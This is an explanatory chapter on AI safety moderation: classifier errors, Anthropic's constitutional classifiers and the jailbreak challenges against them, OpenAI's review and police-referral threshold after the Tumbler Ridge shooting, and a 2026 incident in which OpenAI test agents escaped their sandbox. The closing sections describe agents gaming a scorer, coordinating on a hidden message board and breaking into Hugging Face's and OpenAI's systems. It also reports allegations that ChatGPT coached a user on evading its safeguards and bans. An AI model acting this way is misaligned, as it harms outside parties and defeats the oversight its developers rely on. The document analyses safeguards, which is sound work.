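A better cut-off won't help when the classifier reacts to the wrong words. The services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. They also wrongly flagged people who were arguing against hate speech or reclaiming a slur used against them. Markov and colleagues had seen their own model learn to treat the phrase "all immigrants" as hate, because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. One of the harmless examples warned that threatening to kill all immigrants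 would lead to jail.

Dialect causes similar mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier research which found that features of African-American English were more strongly associated with hate speech labels than features of white-aligned English. That research concerned other classifiers and doesn't give an error rate for OpenAI's. They also cite a study in which OpenAI's classifier flagged a substantial share of 3,309 synopses that GPT models wrote for popular American television shows. The synopsis of a crime drama will describe a crime, and a classifier that scores only the synopsis may not account for its being fiction.

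### Classifiers that read the policy

A classifier trained on labelled examples learns the content policy from the labels, so a developer who wants to exempt crime dramas must collect new labels and retrain it. A language model can instead apply the written policy, as with rule-based rewards.

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes how to develop a moderation policy with GPT-4. Experts write the policy and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, clarify the policy's wording and try again. OpenAI said this cut the time needed to change a policy from months to hours. For large volumes, developers can use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model, which is faster but somewhat less flexible.

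In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that take a policy and a text, then return a decision and the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that they are based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the two models' accuracy. In the hardest test, a model had to apply several policies to each text and was counted as correct only if it got all of them right. The larger safeguard model did so 46.3% of the time, GPT-5 43.2% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. This scoring is strict, since a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 48% of the time. On the public test set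 from 2022, the safeguard models had an F1 score of 82.9%, three points above GPT-5. On ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a chatbot, they scored slightly below GPT-5.

OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a model that reasons from the policy, and it recommends considering them for complex risks. Reasoning about every message is also slow and expensive. During some launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. For biology and self-harm, it first runs small, fast classifiers with high recall, then has Safety Reasoner review the content they flag. Sometimes it runs the slower check in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait, but harmful text may then be visible before OpenAI intervenes.

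Smaller companies may be able to afford the method too. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) found that open-weight reasoning models that fit on a single consumer graphics card detected harmful posts on the social network Bluesky about as accurately as proprietary models, without extra training.

A written policy could allow quoted slurs, fiction and arguments against hate, but gpt-oss-safeguard would still have to recognise them. OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning may include rules that are not in the policy, so its explanations are an imperfect check on whether it did. There is also little evidence of how well it moderates in languages other than English, because OpenAI's tests in 14 of them used exam questions.

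## Classifiers for the gravest risks: Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers that are narrower in scope than a general moderation service. They check the user's prompt, monitor the answer as the model writes it, and can stop it partway through. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) introduced the method.

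Anthropic built the classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on nearly all questions. Someone without training who wants to build a weapon needs detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions, and can't easily tell when an answer is wrong. A universal jailbreak would therefore help them much more than a trick that works on one question.

### From a written list to a classifier

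The "constitution" is a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The version for chemical weapons restricts such things as making or acquiring certain chemicals, and permits school chemistry and explanations of common medicines. (Constitutional AI also uses written principles, but to train the model itself.)

A helpful-only model wrote prompts and answers for the categories on the list. The team removed accidental refusals, then translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise the same content in many forms. Contractors supplied more harmless text. Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples.

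Adding examples generated from the permitted half of the list made the classifiers over 40% more robust, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a stricter cut-off without blocking too much of it.

The input classifier is a language model that evaluates the whole prompt. It is also trained to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, since the output classifier might not be able to interpret a coded answer.

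The output classifier has a harder job, because most services show an answer while the model is still writing it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer if the estimate passes a cut-off. For an answer of $T$ tokens, training minimises

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{next}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \ell(y, p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the estimate after $k$ tokens and $y$ is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The penalty $\ell$ is $-\log p_k$ for a harmful answer and $-\log(1-p_k)$ for a harmless one. An estimate of 0.9 for a harmful answer therefore costs 0.11, while an estimate of 0.1 costs 2.3. Because the penalty applies at every token, the classifier does best by recognising harm early. The term $L_{\text{next}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, preserves its ability to predict text.

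To check whether the classifier acted soon enough, the team took answers to 10,000 jailbreak attempts and cut each one where the service would have stopped it. In 117 cases (1.17%), the user would already have received harmful information. In an earlier test, a programming error in the software around the classifier let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

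### The prototype and the practical version

Anthropic asked outside red teamers to get a prototype to answer ten CBRN questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate the effort at 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's figure of more than 3,000 hours comes from the low end of that range. None of the 113 jailbreak reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

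But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public service. The experiment showed that classifiers could withstand skilled attackers, although this prototype refused too many requests to be practical.

It also produced a rare measurement of what each layer added. The team replayed a sample of the red teamers' prompts on several versions of the system:

| Protection | Successful attacks |
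|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because many red teamers had changed their questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. Safety training stopped few of the remaining attacks, though it would presumably do better against people who asked harmful questions directly.

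For practical use, Sharma and colleagues built classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer list of permitted content. They tested them on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of the attacks succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), an increase that was not statistically significant.

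The thousands of hours of human testing were therefore done on a different system from the one with the low refusal rate. Automated tests are also easier to pass, because they include only attacks that someone has already thought of or that a program can assemble.

The average refusal rate also understates the effect on scientists. The practical version wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, the broad exam used in the filtering experiments, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test written by specialists. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so they expect the problem to shrink as models improve.

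### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February, Anthropic invited anyone to break a system guarded by the new classifiers. To win, a participant had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 13,960 people who tried, 339 got past the first question, and together these 339 spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did so after that, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

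Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even after answering seven questions, participants needed at least three more hours for the last one. The classifiers made attacks slow and difficult, but a large enough group could still find one that worked within a week.

Anthropic says the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses.

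Both points are fair. A third point, that successful jailbreaks gave worse answers than an unguarded model, has weaker support. The answers scored lower on seven of the eight questions but slightly higher on the second, at 4.8 against 4.4. Participants also had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed, as Anthropic acknowledges.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets safeguards according to a model's capabilities. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) applies to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company adopted the standard for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, because it had not established that the model had this capability but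 could no longer rule it out.

At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, so on other subjects Anthropic relied on its older safeguards, including trained refusals. Anthropic defends this narrow scope partly by arguing that few people have a reason to attack a classifier that rarely blocks their requests. Researchers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption.

Several other measures supported the classifiers. Anthropic used slower monitoring models to look for jailbreaks after they occurred, and contractors watched public forums and black markets for them. Anthropic also paid up to $26,000 for a report of a universal jailbreak.

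Before the launch, Anthropic tested the new classifiers on jailbreak attempts that had extracted detailed answers from an early version of the system. The classifiers blocked 98.3% of these attempts, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood the thousands of hours of red teaming. However, the classifiers used in the service were smaller than those in the public challenge and tuned to produce fewer false positives, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust.

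The company relied heavily on repairing weaknesses quickly. To test this, it divided about 16,000 red-team prompts by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. The repair also raised the false positive rate on difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, so hasty patches could gradually block more scientific questions.

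### How much robustness is enough?

Anthropic set no numerical target for ASL-3. It argued that nobody has the real-world statistics to calculate the risk of an AI-assisted attack, and interpreted its standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. This is more honest than inventing a probability, but it leaves the company to judge whether its own obstacles are significant.

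Anthropic's one prediction that others could check in principle was that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers spread over weeks or months, so fixes would keep interrupting the work. But someone with a prepared list could ask dozens of questions in a day. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without further help, though it considered this less likely.

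Sharma and colleagues had offered a rough calculation of the benefit. They imagined a project of 50 steps, with a 95% chance of success at each step for someone using an unguarded model. Their best red teamer had got full detail on six of ten questions. Assuming half the detail on the other four, and a 50% chance of success with half the detail, the average chance per step is

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77.$$

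The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from $0.95^{50}$, about 8%, to $0.77^{50}$, about two in a million. The researchers present this only as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that one failure ends the project. If the attacker could try each step twice, with independent chances, the chance of completing all 50 would fall from 88% to 7%. The classifiers would then make success about 13 times less likely, rather than tens of thousands of times.

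### The nuclear classifier

Testing is harder still when the developer isn't allowed to know which answers are dangerous. Much information about nuclear weapons is classified, so Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's stockpile. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, in what Anthropic believed was the first use of a leading model in a top-secret environment.

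After a year of such tests, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier, which Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) covered that August. NNSA could not give Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. As Anthropic explains, the agency therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed sharing. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. It ran the classifier on these and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then revised the classifier and repeated the process.

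The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, so the perfect score on harmless prompts is based on a fairly small sample. If there were 100 harmless prompts, for example, a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts in general would still flag none of them about one time in twenty.

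The classifier produced some false positives when Anthropic ran it on a portion of real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. These results are encouraging but do not show how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

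### A cheaper successor

By early 2026 Anthropic had found a weakness in checking prompts and answers separately. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material or have the model disguise its answer, so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked dangerous alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run.

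To reduce computation, the team first used a two-stage check, like OpenAI's for biology, in which a small classifier passed about 10% of the traffic to a larger one.

The team then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. If $\psi_t$ is the list of these internal activations at token $t$, the probe's score is

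$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b,$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. The calculation costs almost nothing compared with running another language model.

Training had to deal with two problems. One odd word could produce a high score, so the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens. The other came from giving every token the label of the whole exchange. If a harmful and a harmless answer begin with the same innocent sentence, the classifier learns to give that sentence a score of about 50%. The team therefore weighted the penalty at each token by

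$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight favours high scores. Tokens that look innocent then count for little, and the probe can wait for clear signs of harm. A confident false alarm still incurs a heavy penalty.

In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the decision depends on a weighted average of both scores. The probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated with each other than the scores of two separate classifiers were. The probe and classifier's mistakes overlapped less, which helps explain why they worked well together.

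Cunningham and colleagues compared the successive systems. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
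| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a clear reduction in added computation, from 23.7% to roughly 1%. It also reports an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, the fall was only about a third compared with the first system in the table, and the two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

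The improvement in robustness is less certain. Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which was not universal. At the first system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average in the same number of attempts. But if jailbreaks occurred independently at that rate, red teamers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for improvement over the intermediate systems is even weaker.

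A bounty programme may also miss jailbreaks that better-equipped attackers can find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts working outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Claude Fable 5 and blocked biology

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, while Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. When a classifier flagged a request, the service passed it to a less capable Claude model, so a user whose request was wrongly flagged got a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

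This made a very broad classifier more tolerable, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the range of diverted questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The company judged that Fable 5 could give malicious users abilities they could find nowhere else, and that such users could disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

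Even these safeguards did not prevent the jailbreak that led the US government to impose the export controls on the models that June. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that Anthropic could fix a known weakness, but little evidence of how well the safeguards would withstand new jailbreaks.

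On 7 August Anthropic introduced a biology classifier with a rewritten constitution that described harmless uses in more detail. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Users could now get Fable 5's help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for how many harmful requests the new classifier caught. It said only that its checks showed harmful and dual-use content still generally triggered the classifier.

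Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The system card for its successor, Fable 5.1, describes a similar choice in cybersecurity. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was more capable, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work. It had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

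Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. It gives approved professionals access to Mythos and other Claude models with more permissive safeguards.

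## Human review: the account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A classifier can stop an answer within seconds, but a person usually has to judge whether the user is dangerous. OpenAI's staff had to make that judgement in June 2025 about a ChatGPT user, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. They banned the teenager's account and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the teenager killed eight people.

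### What OpenAI did in June 2025

OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Canada's artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, sixteen days after the shooting. The company's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then examined it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), the company's detection systems look for misuse, including furthering violence.

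The reviewers found that the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies, and OpenAI closed the account that month. But they did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for referring the account to the police.

OpenAI confirmed to the press that staff had considered contacting the police, according to the Canadian news channel CP24 (2026). The known details of the internal debate come from journalists. Fortune (2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees took part. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by the law firm Edelson that calls on OpenAI to disclose what it knew, alleges that some employees wanted to call the police and that the company's leaders decided against it.

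OpenAI did not say at the time what the user had typed, so outsiders could not tell whether the reviewers had misjudged the conversations or correctly applied a rule that was too strict.

### Findings and allegations since the shooting

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) gave the official account the next day in *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026). Six victims died at the town's secondary school, five of them pupils aged 12 or 13. A woman and an 11-year-old boy died in a house. The 18-year-old shooter also died, apparently by suicide, and two wounded victims were in serious condition.

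OpenAI later discovered that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account. O'Leary wrote that the company already had a system for spotting banned users who return, but found this account only after the shooter's name became public. She did not say when the shooter had opened the account or what it contained.

In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones made more serious allegations about ChatGPT itself. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the magazine reported that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting requests as fiction. The magazine did not describe its sources. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds that the chatbot reportedly gave tips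 on avoiding another ban. If these allegations are true, the model's trained refusals failed with this user, as the human review did.

OpenAI faces several lawsuits over the shooting. In July, the RCMP's *Statement on Tumbler Ridge criminal investigation and recent announcement* (2026) confirmed that the criminal investigation was still open, that the FBI was helping to analyse digital evidence and that charges remained possible. A coroner's inquest was also pending. Nobody has established that a report to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

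### From an automated flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's review process. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag possible violations. Many flags will be wrong, since a violent sentence might come from a novelist, a history student or someone describing a nightmare. Trained reviewers therefore read each flagged message alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour.

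A reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it a low priority, decide that the user has broken the rules, or send the case for closer review. If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

OpenAI investigates a small number of cases in more depth when there are signs of serious harm outside the service. Staff assess the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

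In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account without referring it to the police. A ban keeps the person off the service, but it also prevents OpenAI from seeing what they write next, unless it recognises them on another account. If OpenAI makes a referral, the police can visit the person, ask about weapons and compare the report with what they already know.

### Where to set the threshold

OpenAI's referral threshold is how much evidence of danger it needs before it gives a private conversation to the police. In June 2025, reviewers looked for evidence of planning. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, so a user need not mention a target, a weapon or a time for a case to be referred. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the Tumbler Ridge account under the newer rules.

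OpenAI began working with outside experts on these criteria several months before her letter, and therefore before the shooting. She did not say whether staff had re-examined accounts banned under the old rules. If they had not, a looser threshold could help only with users the system flagged after the change.

A simple calculation helps explain why people disagree about the right threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that a user will carry out an attack, and $q$ the chance that a police report would prevent it. If $H$ is the harm of an attack and $C$ the harm of a needless report, reporting does more good than harm when

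$$p\,q\,H > (1-p)\,C.$$

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless report, and a report has a one-in-ten chance of preventing it. OpenAI should report anyone whose probability of attacking is above $1/101$, or about 1%. About 99 out of 100 people just above that threshold would never have attacked anyone. Someone who thinks an attack is 10,000 times as bad would set the threshold at about 0.1%.

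The best argument for reporting earlier is that "imminent and credible" sounds much stricter than a 1% risk. But no reviewer can reliably tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk by reading a chat, and a needless report can do much more harm than wasting a police visit. According to Edelson's post, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. People who have violent thoughts but don't want to act on them may also stop asking for help if they expect the company to call the police. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody can count the conversations that never take place.

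Canadian authorities have pressed OpenAI on safety and privacy. After Solomon spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI agreed to strengthen its referral criteria and bring Canadian mental health and legal experts into its safety office. BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* reports this agreement and also says that four regulators found OpenAI had broken privacy laws, including by using personal data without consent. These findings are a reason to be wary of letting a company search and share conversations freely, though they do not rule out police reports in an emergency.

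David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must report users. According to Fortune, he called Altman's apology to the town in April "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". A legal threshold would let elected politicians decide how to weigh missed attacks against needless reports, instead of leaving that to each company.

The case for a lower threshold for police referral is strongest for accounts that have already worried several employees, as the Tumbler Ridge account had. Such accounts are probably rare, so referring more of them would add relatively few false alarms. The case for sending a classifier's flags straight to the police is much weaker, because most of the people reported could be harmless.

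### When reviewers disagree

According to press reports, OpenAI employees disagreed about whether to call the police. People often disagree even on much easier tasks, such as ranking answers for InstructGPT.

The way a company settles disagreements can matter as much as its written threshold. Imagine three reviewers who each escalate 70% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones, and whose mistakes are independent:

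| Rule for escalating a case | Dangerous cases escalated | Harmless cases escalated |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 70% | 10% |
| At least two of three must agree | 78% | 3% |
| Any one of three can escalate | 97% | 27% |

Letting any reviewer escalate a case makes sense if the next step is a closer look by a specialist, since a false alarm then wastes little more than the specialist's time. Requiring reviewers to agree makes more sense just before a police report. Real reviewers make some of the same mistakes, as layered safeguards do, so a second and third reviewer will add less than the table suggests.

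OpenAI's April description gives no figure for how often its reviewers disagree and no rule for what happens when they do. OpenAI allows users to appeal against enforcement decisions, which can correct an unfair ban. But people who might be in danger can't challenge a decision not to call the police, because they don't know OpenAI has made it.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

In a post on 30 October 2026, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, OpenAI announced a safety report that it had not yet published. Rijo (2026) writes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with further editions every six months.

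According to the post, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or about two a day. As Rijo points out, OpenAI did not give the number for any earlier quarter, so the figure can't show whether the rules adopted since June 2025 have led to more referrals. The company also did not say how many cases involved a threat to a particular person, how many led to an arrest, or which countries they concerned.

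OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His detention therefore began around 20 June, so the referral must have come before the quarter the figure covers.

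His lawyer says he is innocent and that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were missing, investigators could not tell whether he raised the subject of violence himself or was responding to something the chatbot wrote. The case may still have protected a child, but it also shows how much a referral can harm someone whom no court has convicted.

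OpenAI reports far more suspected child abuse than planned violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but OpenAI largely decides for itself when to report a violent conversation. Governments made 28 emergency requests for user data over the same six months, according to the page.

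The October post also announced changes that should leave fewer decisions to reviewers. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking, and will give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems. It will also be able to end a chat when a user fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. These rules will block some legitimate questions from historians and journalists. A pause could give OpenAI a milder option than a ban, but nobody outside the company is alerted to it. The same is true of a ban, except that since July OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

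OpenAI says the coming report will include anonymised examples and data on how well its safeguards work. Rijo notes that the company has not promised to publish referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of chats ended automatically. To judge the threshold, outsiders would also need to know how many referrals the police considered credible, and how many users became violent after OpenAI reviewed them but did not refer them.

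### The workers who label disturbing text

Before a classifier can flag violent or abusive text, people have to read and label many examples of it. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in the TIME article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama for this work in late 2021. Sama's employees in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate. OpenAI used the labels to build a tool to detect such text in ChatGPT's answers and in training data.

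OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered other costs, such as infrastructure and team leaders' salaries.

Sama employees told TIME they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes, but Sama put the number at 70, or one every eight minutes or so. All four workers TIME interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred, and some said they had struggled to get individual counselling. Sama said individual and group sessions with licensed therapists were available at any time.

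OpenAI told TIME that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It said it had understood that workers could refuse assignments without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

Two months after the investigation, OpenAI listed its protections for annotators, who could opt out of unpleasant tasks, were to receive a market wage and had ways to give feedback, in GPT-4's system card. For sensitive material, OpenAI used measures provided by its contractors, such as compulsory breaks and blurred or greyscale images, and labelled projects clearly so that nobody would be surprised by the content. It also surveyed the wellbeing of workers managed by contractors.

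These are sensible protections, but blurring doesn't help people whose job is to read descriptions of abuse. "A market wage" can also be very low where jobs are scarce, and the card gave neither the wages nor the survey results. OpenAI's April 2026 description of human review covers the reviewers' training and the limits on their access to users' data, but not their pay, how many cases they handle in a shift or what psychological support they receive.

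## Harm before release: OpenAI's models under test in 2026

Account bans, classifiers and human reviewers deal mainly with people who use a released model. In July 2026, during an internal test with no outside user involved, OpenAI's models escaped the sandbox meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### From the first message to the public disclosure

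The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an AI agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden text as proof. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that, to measure the most its models could do, it reduced their refusals on cybersecurity and left out the classifiers that block dangerous activity in its public service. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had already released, and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. The prototype was responsible for most of the attack.

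OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to 12 May, two months earlier, when an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately and offline, but over the following weeks they built a shared message board, and some reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed signs of both in late May. But the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Their repairs happened to erase the board, but testing resumed, and the agents had made another by 8 July.

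From 11 to 13 July, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also used a few accounts on other online services without permission. Some then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. The damage appears to have been limited, according to *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

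Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the attack to its models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

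### Cheating on impossible tasks

OpenAI at first thought the agents had broken in to steal the answers to the test. It then let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the July message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained by cheating.

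OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents allowed a very large amount of computing power for reasoning kept trying riskier methods instead of giving up.

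This was reward hacking, the same problem that arises when a model learns to exploit a grader. OpenAI found that similar cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the prototype, and that training had reinforced it. Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on. Others refused to take part. One paused over whether the attack was authorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO".

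### The safeguards missing from the test

Reducing the refusals was normal for a test of dangerous capabilities. But once a developer has weakened the refusals and removed the classifiers, other measures have to prevent harm. In this test, OpenAI relied largely on the sandbox.

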